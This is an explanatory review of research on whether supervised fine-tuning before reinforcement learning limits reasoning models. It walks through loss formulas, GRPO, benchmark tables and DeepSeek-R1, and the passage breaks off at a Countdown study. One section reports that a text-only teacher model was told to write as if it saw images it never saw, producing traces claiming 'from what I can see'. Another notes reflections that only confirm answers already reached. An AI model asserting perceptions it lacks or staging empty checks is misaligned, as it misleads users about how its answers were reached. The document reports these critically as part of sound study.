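# Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning: whether it locks models into imitated reasoning, and how to tell imitation from reasoning

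## How the two training stages work, and what lock-in would mean

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer it. Most are trained in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems itself and receives a reward when its final answer is right. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of research on the inner workings of these models, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this order the dominant recipe. Researchers disagree about how SFT affects the RL that follows. Some think it leaves the model with a rigid way of reasoning that RL cannot change, while others think RL achieves little without it.

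### Copying a teacher

The process starts with a pretrained model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating.

SFT needs example answers. To get them, researchers give a set of problems to a stronger reasoning model, the teacher, and collect its traces, meaning the written reasoning that comes before the final answer. They often throw out the traces that end in a wrong answer. Training a student model on what remains is called distillation. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out the standard loss in their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. For a single example it comes to

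L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the student gives to the first token of the teacher's text, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token given the first, and so on through the trace and the answer. Training changes the student's weights to lower L, which pushes each of these probabilities towards 1.

The loss has no term for whether a token matters to the solution. Suppose the teacher's trace opens with "Hmm" and the student, which would normally open with "First", gives "Hmm" a probability of 0.01. That adds 4.6 to the loss. Later, the teacher writes "12" after "3 × 4 =", which adds only 0.02 because the student already gives "12" a probability of 0.98. "Hmm" contributes over two hundred times as much as the arithmetic, although the solution doesn't need it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the same effect in terms of the update,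 which moves the student towards each token in proportion to how unlikely the student was to produce it. Training therefore pushes the student strongly towards unfamiliar phrasing as well as unfamiliar steps of real reasoning.

A problem often has several valid solutions, and the teacher's trace is only one of them. Even if the student could already solve the problem its own way, SFT also penalizes it for every token where its solution differs from the trace. This problem motivates *RASFT*, a less rigid form of SFT proposed by Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026).

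Yu and colleagues nevertheless argue that long traces force a model to learn how problems are solved, because it could not predict the traces from surface patterns alone. That may be true in practice, but it does not follow from the loss. A student can predict "12" by multiplying or by remembering the example, and L is the same in both cases.

### Trial and reward

Most studies in this debate use an RL algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model draws a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a reward. DeepSeekMath drew 64 answers per question and scored them with a separately trained reward model. The variant that matters here, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, has an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything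 else. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Take a group of eight answers, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the estimate depends on the convention; dividing by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

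With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on f, the fraction of the group that is correct: √((1 − f)/f) for a correct answer and −√(f/(1 − f)) for a wrong one. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. The largest advantages come from problems where the group's answers are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the algorithm's biases.

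When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) GRPO therefore needs a model that gets the same problem right on some attempts and wrong on others.

Two further parts of the algorithm limit how far the model moves. One clips the effect of any single update. The other penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, which DeepSeekMath notes is usually the model produced by SFT. The penalty therefore keeps models trained with and without SFT close to different reference models. This could cause some of what looks like a lasting effect of copying, so a careful comparison has to report how strong the penalty was.

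### Learning from one's own attempts

DeepSeekMath also shows that SFT and GRPO are more similar than they look. Both adjust the probability of tokens in some text. They differ in where the text comes from and how much weight each token gets. SFT uses someone else's text and gives every token a weight of 1. GRPO uses the model's own text, and the weight comes mainly from the advantage, so it can be negative, which lowers the token's probability.

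Training on a teacher's text and training on the model's own text each have drawbacks. Thinking Machines Lab compares learning from a teacher's traces to watching a chess grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation its training did not cover, and its errors compound. Training on the student's own attempts, as RL does, avoids this, but the feedback is sparse because a single reward for a long answer does not show which step went wrong. SFT, by contrast, supplies a target at every token. RL also reinforces only what the model happens to produce, so an approach the model never tries is never rewarded.

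It also helps if the attempts are recent. The DeepSeekMath team took a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT and compared two ways of fine-tuning it on correct answers. One used answers sampled from the starting model, and the other used answers sampled from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later, when the model had moved away from its starting point.

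By 2026 a third method was established, in which a student model writes the answer and a teacher model grades it token by token. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it alongside the other two.

### Two measures of range

If RL depends on varied attempts, the natural worry about SFT is that it makes a model's attempts too similar. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. At a given point in the text it is

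H = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …)

with one term for each token in the vocabulary, q being that token's probability. Two tokens at 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06, and the model will write nearly the same thing every time. Researchers usually report an average over many positions, and *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) gives 0.03 as a level that typically counts as "entropy collapse".

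*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports an empirical relation between entropy H and reward R during RL, R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b are fitted constants. Reward rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. On this account, a model that leaves SFT with little entropy has little room to gain reward by reducing it further. That would be a mechanism for lock-in, but the relation is only a curve fitted to training runs, and a and b need not be the same for two models with different training histories. RL also lowers entropy by itself, an effect that *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes mainly to tokens with positive advantages, so low entropy at the end of training does not show that SFT was responsible.

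Average entropy can also be misleading, because much of a trace is predictable filler. The tokens with high entropy are often the ones that set the direction of the argument ("however", "because") or start a check of earlier work. Two models with the same average entropy could differ a lot at those tokens.

The other measure, pass@k, looks at outcomes. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) give the standard way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

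pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only wrong answers. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible selections and 56 of them are all wrong, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 0.67. It is biased, and on average too low. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

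A hypothetical example shows why pass@k matters for later RL. A narrow model always solves 40 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 60. A broad model solves each of the 100 on 30% of its attempts. The narrow model has higher accuracy, 40% against 30%, but its pass@8 is still 40%, while the broad model's is 94%. Suppose both are then trained with GRPO, using groups of eight attempts per problem. The narrow model's attempts in each group are either all right or all wrong, so it learns nothing. About 94% of the broad model's groups contain both right and wrong attempts, which it can learn from. The broad model is therefore the better candidate for RL, although choosing by accuracy before RL would favor the narrow one.

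### Three claims under one name

*SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025) conflates three statements in its lock-in claim, each of which can be true or false independently: that a model trained with SFT and then RL has a lower final score than one trained with RL alone, that it improves less during RL, and that SFT narrows the range of solutions it will try.

The invented scores below compare a model trained with RL alone with three versions of the same model that were first trained with different SFT recipes. All figures are percentages, except the gain, which is in percentage points.

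| Training | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL | RL gain | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 30 | 50 | 20 | 75 |
| SFT recipe A, then RL | 48 | 56 | 8 | 80 |
| SFT recipe B, then RL | 22 | 45 | 23 | 77 |
| SFT recipe C, then RL | 36 | 57 | 21 | 65 |

Recipe A produces a much smaller gain than RL alone, but the model still finishes six points higher because most of its improvement came from SFT. Someone who wants the best model would choose A over RL alone, while someone studying plasticity (how far further training can still improve a model) would call A a case of lock-in. A's gain is smaller partly because it had less room to improve, though it also removed a smaller share of its remaining errors (15% against 29%). Recipe B damages the model and RL repairs only part of the damage, so the final score is lower although the gain is larger. Recipe C has higher accuracy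 and a larger gain, but it leaves more problems that the model fails to solve even in 64 attempts.

An experiment therefore needs a model trained with RL alone, scores from just before and just after RL, and some measure of range. Many papers report only the final score. That shows which recipe scored higher, but not whether the lower-scoring model had become harder to train.

### Three things called imitation

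"Imitated reasoning" is just as ambiguous. In its mildest sense, it means copied style, where the model writes "wait" or "let me double-check" because the teacher did, without really checking anything. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which student models picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. Empty checking is not unique to SFT, however. Hu and colleagues report research finding that when reasoning models write reflections, these mostly confirm an answer the model has already reached and rarely change it.

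A model may also be recalling a solution by repeating steps from its training for the same problem or a very similar one. Its trace can be flawless, but the weakness appears when someone changes the numbers or rules so that those steps no longer work.

The last meaning concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what led the model to its answer. At the extreme, the trace plays no part, and the model would have given the same answer if the trace had been cut short or corrupted. Researchers can test this by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

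These properties can occur independently. A model can copy all its mannerisms from a teacher and still depend on every line it writes to reach its answer. A recalled solution can also produce the answer, if the model recites it and then copies the last line. RL is not guaranteed to prevent any of this, because GRPO rewards the final answer and assigns the same advantage to every token before it, including those that don't contribute to the answer. Counting the "waits" in a trace gives evidence only about style and cannot distinguish a real check from an empty one.

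### The main positions

Some researchers think that copying a teacher confines a model to the teacher's habits, so it is better to begin RL directly. Others think RL needs a cold start, a short SFT stage that prepares the model for it. The usual example is DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues recount that its developers found RL alone was slow and produced unstructured text in mixed languages. A third group thinks both sides are generalising from particular recipes, and that the outcome depends on how many examples the model copies and which ones. A fourth group objects to the fixed order and would combine copying and reward in a single stage. Still others doubt that RL adds much ability, in which case the main question about SFT is which solutions it enables the model to find.

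## The case that imitating first blocks later learning

The lock-in claim has its plainest statement in research on vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. In April 2025 Chen and colleagues released *SFT or RL?* as a preprint. They trained several such models with SFT, with RL, and with SFT followed by RL. SFT, they concluded, "often locks aligned models into imitative, rigid reasoning modes that impede further learning". ("Aligned" here means already tuned to follow instructions.)

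Chen and colleagues base their explanation on what they call "pseudo reasoning paths". A student model that copies a stronger model's traces learns to write text that resembles reasoning, but many of the steps are long-winded, hesitant or wrong. Some contain "pseudo aha moments", where the model writes as though it had caught a mistake when it has only picked up the phrase. Chen and colleagues regard reasoning as a native ability that RL brings out and SFT does not. They argue that SFT improves the model's performance at the start of RL but lowers the level it can eventually reach, because the copied traces narrow the range of approaches it explores. This view was consistent with other work at the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had learned to reason through RL without any SFT, and another group had just published *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

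### A teacher that never saw the images

Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. It reads only text, so they had GPT-4o write a detailed caption of each image and gave DeepSeek-R1 the caption along with the question. For some datasets they added more information, such as the instructions for drawing each scene in CLEVR-Math, a set of computer-drawn scenes of colored shapes.

The team told DeepSeek-R1 to write as if it were looking at the image and never to mention a caption. Another OpenAI model then replaced any remaining references to a description with references to the image. An automatic verifier compared each final answer with the known one, and the team discarded examples with wrong answers, but no step checked whether the reasoning matched the image. In one sample trace about a scatter plot, DeepSeek-R1 writes that "from what I can see" the red dots trend downward, although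 it had not seen the plot.

The last step split the examples between the two training stages. The team searched the traces for words such as "wait", "hmm", "again", "mistake" and "check", which they took as signs of an aha moment and therefore of a hard problem. The search also matched parts of words, so "against" counted as "again". Traces with a match went into the RL set and the rest into the SFT set. The SFT set had 126,413 examples and the RL set had 25,195, with no overlap. About 47,000 of the SFT examples came from an earlier dataset, LLaVA-CoT, rather than from DeepSeek-R1.

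### How far the scores fell

The team tested every model on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic and averaged the results. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored 31.8 before any further training, 21.6 after SFT on 25,000 examples, and 12.7 after SFT on all 126,000. Chen and colleagues write these losses as 10.2% and 19.1%, but they are percentage points. The model lost 32% and 60% of its original score. After SFT on the full set, the two 7-billion-parameter models in the study lost 45.4% of their original scores, nearly as much as the 47.2% lost by the two smaller models.

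SFT alone did great harm, but that isn't enough to establish lock-in, so the team also ran GRPO on models with and without prior SFT. GRPO's rewards came from automatic checks and, for open-ended questions, from a separate reward model.

| Starting model | GRPO alone | SFT on 25,000 examples, then GRPO | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 32.5 | 19.8 | −12.7 | −39% |
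| Qwen2-VL-7B, base version | 30.7 | 25.7 | −5.0 | −16% |

The preprint's introduction reports a loss of "12.7%" for the instruction-tuned model and an average loss of "8.9%" over the two models. Both figures are again in percentage points.

Smaller amounts of SFT did not help much. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SFT on 5,000 examples before GRPO led to a score "13.5%" below GRPO alone, and using 10,000 examples narrowed the gap by only 0.8. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the 13.5% is relative or in points, but they give nearly all their other score differences in points. Assuming the comparison is with their final 3B model, which scored 35.4, the model trained on 5,000 examples finished at about 21.9 if the gap is in points, or about 30.6 if it is relative. Both are below the 31.8 it scored before any training.

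They also plotted the reward during RL. The model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples began at about 0.20 and ended at about 0.35. The model without SFT began at about 0.05, soon overtook it and ended at about 0.5. This is the study's best evidence that SFT blocks later learning, because the model with SFT started ahead and still finished behind.

### Damage or blocked learning

A low final score after SFT and RL can mean that SFT damaged the model and RL did not repair it, or that SFT made the model less able to learn from RL. The benchmark scores mostly show damage.

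Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct scored 28.8 before this training, and GRPO alone raised its score by 3.7 points. With SFT before GRPO, the model finished 12.7 points behind the one trained with GRPO alone. If SFT had only stopped the model from learning during RL, the gap would have been 3.7 points. Unless RL itself made the model worse, at least nine points of the gap are damage from SFT that RL did not undo.

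It is harder to tell how much RL improved the damaged model, because Chen and colleagues give no average score for it between SFT and GRPO. Across the four models in the study, SFT on 25,000 examples cut scores by an average of about 32%. If this model's score fell by the same percentage, it scored about 19.5 before GRPO and gained almost nothing from it. That would suggest SFT blocked later learning as well as damaging the model, but the estimate relies on an average from other models.

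The reward curves only partly avoid this problem. A reply earned zero reward whenever the program could not extract an answer from it. An untrained model that solves about a third of the benchmark questions but earns a reward of only 0.05 is probably failing to present its answers in the required form, although the RL questions were also meant to be hard. Much of its early gain in reward may therefore come from learning the format, which the other model had already learned through SFT. If so, the SFT model's higher starting reward is little evidence of better reasoning, and it may have been the weaker model from the start.

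RL was also short, lasting 49 training steps, or one pass over the RL questions with four attempts at each. A model that starts many points behind could need far longer to recover. GRPO's reference penalty may also have kept such a model close to its damaged starting point.

Several details of the SFT stage make the damage itself look less typical. The 25,000 examples were not a random sample of the 126,000. The team chose those with the highest perplexity, which is exp(L/n) for an example with n tokens and loss L: a perplexity of 10 means that the student gave the tokens a typical probability of one in ten. They expected these harder examples to teach more. But a text can be improbable because it contains difficult reasoning, because its style is foreign to the student, or because it describes things that the student cannot find in the image. The loss pushes hardest on exactly such tokens.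 The runs with 5,000 and 10,000 examples used the extreme end of the same ranking, so they reduced the amount of copying and made the material stranger at the same time. They do not show what a small dose of ordinary traces would do. (High perplexity is not the whole story either, since the full set did more damage than the selected part.)

Training was also unstable. According to the appendix, the loss spiked during SFT of Qwen2-VL-7B on the 25,000 examples and the model collapsed, so the team repeated the run until the curve looked normal. They do not report the learning rate for SFT. In all benchmark tests, they cut answers off at 800 tokens. Models trained on long traces write longer answers, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. Chen and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

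Chen and colleagues blame copied self-correction, but by their own description the SFT set contains no traces with aha moments, because they had moved those to the RL set. The model that scored 19.8 therefore cannot have been harmed by copying them. One of the appendix samples from the SFT set does contain the word "Wait", but the same group of samples includes one from a dataset that the team used only for RL, so the samples may be mislabeled. Chen and colleagues also trained the 3B model separately on 55,000 traces with aha moments, and its score fell to 21.3, close to the 21.6 it fell to after training on 25,000 traces without them. The habit of writing "wait" was therefore not what harmed these models.

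### Experiments that record both stages

Two later studies report scores from before and after RL, which lets us distinguish damage from blocked learning. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about videos. They left out SFT and explained why with an experiment on three benchmarks. VideoMME and MVBench mostly test perception, while VideoMMMU requires more reasoning.

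| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 | 62.6 |
| SFT | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 | 59.3 |
| RL | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 | 64.6 |
| SFT, then RL | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 | 59.8 |

On average, SFT followed by RL scored 4.7 points lower than RL alone. SFT had already lowered the score by 3.3 points before RL began. The other 1.4 points come from a smaller gain during RL, 0.5 points compared with 2.0 without SFT. About 70% of the gap is therefore lasting damage from SFT, and the rest is reduced learning during RL. The pattern varies by benchmark. On VideoMME, the model with SFT gained more from RL than the model without it, probably because it was recovering points lost during SFT. On MVBench, it gained 0.3 points, compared with 4.1 for RL alone.

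Some objections to the earlier study do not apply here. The evaluation allowed 4,096 tokens, enough that no answer was cut off, and one pass over the 83,000 RL examples in batches of 256 takes more than 300 steps. But the study tested only one model and one set of copied traces, and Liu and colleagues blame the quality of those traces. Their conclusion that poor examples distort a strong model and give RL a bad starting point is a narrower claim than lock-in.

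*The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for blocked learning. ("Long-CoT" refers to long traces.) It comes from a different group than *SFT or RL?* but also used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SFT alone raised the model's average over five benchmarks from 50.3 to 51.4, and RL alone raised it to 55.1. The same RL method applied after SFT left the average at 51.4, and cutting SFT from four passes over the data to one did not help. A short RL run is an unlikely explanation, since about 34,000 questions, two passes and batches of 128 imply some 530 steps. Truncation is also unlikely, because the evaluation allowed 24,000 tokens.

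Chen, Yu and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the way of answering it learned during SFT. Another possible explanation is that they used the same questions for SFT and RL. By the time RL began, the model had trained on correct solutions to these questions up to four times and may have solved many of them on every attempt, which would leave GRPO nothing to learn from. The model would then stop improving even if it could still learn from new problems. Running RL on questions that SFT had not covered would distinguish between these explanations. The team also kept the penalty for drifting from the reference model, because RL without it had become unstable when they started from the untrained model.

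### Traces from a teacher that can see

If the traces caused the problem in *SFT or RL?*, training the same models on different traces should give a different result. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained the same four Qwen models on about 50,000 traces from larger Qwen vision-language models. These teacher models were given the images, and their wording was probably more familiar to the students because both belong to the same model family. The roughly 30,000 RL examples came from the same source.

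SFT now raised the score of every model, and SFT followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone on all four. The team repeated the comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the reference penalty and discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. SFT followed by DAPO scored higher than DAPO alone on three models and 0.1 points lower on the fourth.

The studies in the following table use different benchmarks, so scores from different studies are not comparable, but the gains within each row are.

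| Study and model | Untrained | After SFT | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO | RL gain without SFT | RL gain after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B | 28.8 | not given | 32.5 | 19.8 | 3.7 | unknown |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.3 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 51.4 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Yu, He and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
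| Yu, He and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Yu, He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Yu, He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

This comparison contradicts the general claim that lock-in lowers final scores, because models that copied suitable traces ended higher. It gives more support to the claim that SFT reduces the gains from RL. In five of the six rows with complete figures, RL added less after SFT than without it, and the exception was the weakest model. The reference penalty and the uninformative groups cannot fully explain the smaller gains, because DAPO removes both and the same three models still gained less after SFT. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, gained 1.7 points after SFT and 8.2 without it.

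A smaller gain from RL does not necessarily mean the model is rigid, though. SFT and RL may teach some of the same things, so a model that has already learned them through SFT has less to gain from RL. If that happened in the experiments of Yu, He and colleagues, the small gains are harmless. But it cannot explain the result of the Synergy Dilemma experiment, where SFT had added only 1.1 points and RL still added nothing.

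The comparison also does not show that the text-only teacher caused the harm in *SFT or RL?*, because the two studies also differ in how they selected traces, how long they ran RL and how they evaluated the models. Chen, Yu and colleagues found that 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 about purely textual problems raised their model's average on image benchmarks from 50.3 to 52.5, so a text-only teacher can evidently help a vision-language model. The harm may come from traces in which a text-only teacher writes as if it could see the image. When the teacher works from a caption, its trace may rely on facts that are missing from the image or hard to make out in it, and the student learns to assert them anyway. This problem does not arise with textual problems, where the student can read every fact that the trace relies on.

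### Losing sight of the image

Answer length could also explain the poor results, without lock-in or a bad teacher. As a vision-language model writes a longer answer, it may attend more to its own text and less to the picture, so SFT on long traces would lower scores simply by making answers longer. The reward experiment of Chen and colleagues is consistent with this: the model trained with RL alone wrote the shortest answers, and the one that had copied 10,000 examples wrote the longest.

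Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, call this "visual forgetting". They interrupted three published reasoning models at various points in their traces and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose over the early part of the trace, then leveled off and sometimes fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual perception, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak. They then sorted one model's errors (Vision-R1's) using GPT-5. Misreadings of the image made up 55% of the errors and faulty logic 33%. In most of the misreadings, the model would have answered correctly if it had stopped at some earlier point, though this test is generous because it counts any stopping point that happens to give the right answer.

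In an example trace, the share of the model's attention on the image fell almost to nothing as the text grew. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, so the team also inserted the image again at four points in the trace, which raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Prompting the model to look back at the image also helped. These gains are good evidence that neglecting the image causes some errors.

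Perception is a weak point in other studies too. *From Seeing to Thinking* (ICML 2026) reports that nearly 87% of mistakes began with a misread image, and that models learn perception better through RL than through SFT on captions. Liu and colleagues found that several RL-trained video models did at least as well on perception benchmarks when they answered directly as when they wrote a reasoning trace first. VideoChat-R1, for instance, scored 65.7 on VideoMME without a trace and 63.9 with one.

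However, neglect does not adequately explain the results in *SFT or RL?*. Tian and colleagues measured effects of only a point or two, and these were weakest on MathVerse and LogicVista, two of the six benchmarks on which Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct ended nine points below its untrained score. Neglect is also not unique to SFT, since one of their three models was VLAA-Thinker, which Chen and colleagues trained with RL alone. The three models differ in much besides SFT, so the experiment cannot show whether SFT makes neglect worse. To find out, researchers could train one model with and without SFT before RL, show both versions the image again partway through their traces, and see whether the gap between them closes.

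SFT may impair visual perception more directly than by lengthening answers. *OpenVLThinker*, a study presented at NeurIPS 2025, attributes the frequent losses after SFT on text-based reasoning to "imprecise visual grounding", meaning that the words don't match the picture. That fits a teacher that worked from captions without seeing the images better than it fits gradual forgetting. It would also explain why SFT did so much damage in *SFT or RL?*, while SFT on traces from teachers with access to the images raised scores.

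### The published version

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) published *SFT or RL?* later in 2025 with a milder abstract. The preprint's abstract presents SFT's harm to later RL as the key finding, whereas the main result in the journal's abstract is that RL works better than SFT for training these models. Chen and colleagues still report that combining SFT with GRPO hurts performance, but they list it among several "intriguing findings" and drop the sentence about locking models into rigid reasoning. They add that SFT can help models that struggle to follow reasoning instructions, and conclude that "only a minimal amount of SFT data is necessary". The study's project page carries the TMLR label but still shows the preprint's abstract, so readers can easily mistake the stronger wording for the published version.

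The new wording is easier to defend, but two parts of it fit poorly with the preprint's experiments. It still attributes the loss of performance to pseudo aha moments, although traces with and without them lowered performance equally. And the smallest amount of SFT tested before RL, 5,000 examples, left the 3B model below its untrained score. Support for using a small amount of SFT comes instead from *VisualThinker*, where RL without SFT brought a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model to 59.47% on CVBench, a test of visual perception, and adding a small amount of cold-start data brought it to 70.58%.

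## The case that imitating first makes reinforcement learning possible

RL can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time, so a model that never reaches a correct answer in a readable form learns nothing from RL. Supporters of a cold start argue that SFT solves this problem by training the model to copy a teacher until it produces some correct, readable answers, which RL can then reinforce.

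A little arithmetic shows how much a small improvement can matter here. A model that solves a problem with probability p gets at least one correct answer in a group of G attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.001 and groups of eight, only 0.8% of groups give the model anything to learn from. If SFT raises p to 0.1, 57% do, which is about seventy times as many, even though the model still fails nine times out of ten.

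Researchers run into this problem in practice. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 answers to each training problem before RL and kept only the problems the model got right between 1 and 15 times. On one set of algorithmic puzzles, their models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters got nothing right in 16 attempts, so the team switched to models with 7 and 8 billion. One of the larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been through SFT at Meta, but the other, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved at the puzzles under RL without any SFT by the team. A stronger starting model can therefore also supply the first successes, as can easier problems.

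### DeepSeek's two models

Both sides of the debate cite two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes training the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with RL and no SFT. The researchers suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model explored. The appendix of their preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains more specifically that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model would benefit from learning.

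That objection applies to human solutions, not to distillation. The same passage of the preprint recommends training other models on the traces that R1-Zero discovered. It also claims to demonstrate that SFT "may impede" exploration, but R1-Zero's success shows only that this model could succeed without SFT, not whether SFT would have held it back.

The team prompted the model to put its reasoning and its answer inside separate tags. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to using the tags. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the current one, so the penalty for drifting from the reference did not tie the model to its starting point. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

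R1-Zero is therefore a counterexample to the claim that RL always needs a cold start, but it fits the argument about first successes. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts. The 15.6% is an average, so the success rate will have been much lower on some problems. DeepSeek trained the starting model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the preprint, this text included a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. The developers say they did not add such answers deliberately. They conclude that the base model had already seen a significant amount of reasoning, which enabled it to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. In that sense, R1-Zero had already imitated reasoning during pretraining, before RL began.

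The second model, DeepSeek-R1, did get a cold start. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its training covered little besides problems with checkable answers. The team went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. They then ran RL, a second round of SFT that included material unrelated to reasoning, and a final round of RL. Guo and colleagues report scores at each stage:

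| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
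| Arena-Hard (user preference) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero scored 77.9 on AIME, and the model that scored 59.0 was trained separately from the base model on a few thousand cold-start examples. If the base model's 15.6 is the right starting point, those examples raised its score by about 43 points. Guo and colleagues instead compare the second model with R1-Zero, call its lower score a "partial degradation", and blame the small size of the cold-start set.

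R1's first RL stage then added 15 points, compared with 62 for R1-Zero, and finished 3.9 points behind it. RL also added less after SFT in the vision-language studies, but the R1 and R1-Zero runs differed in more than SFT. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens in the last part of its training, and its accuracy jumped when the team raised the limit to that level. R1's first RL stage kept the limit at 32,768. It also added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance.

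The CNMO and GPQA rows, where R1-Zero stays ahead of the final R1 by 9.3 and 4.3 points, could support the lock-in view. The programming row and the last two rows could support using a cold start. The clearest effect of the cold start is on following instructions. It did not fix language mixing by itself, since the team also needed a reward to address it, and even the final R1 may reason in English when the question is in another language. DeepSeek added the stage mostly to improve the model's writing and its abilities beyond reasoning, having already seen that the model could learn to reason without a cold start.

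### Two small models and a number game

Few developers have a base model as strong as DeepSeek's. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied two much weaker base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with 3 billion parameters. They trained both to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires search but hardly any mathematical knowledge.

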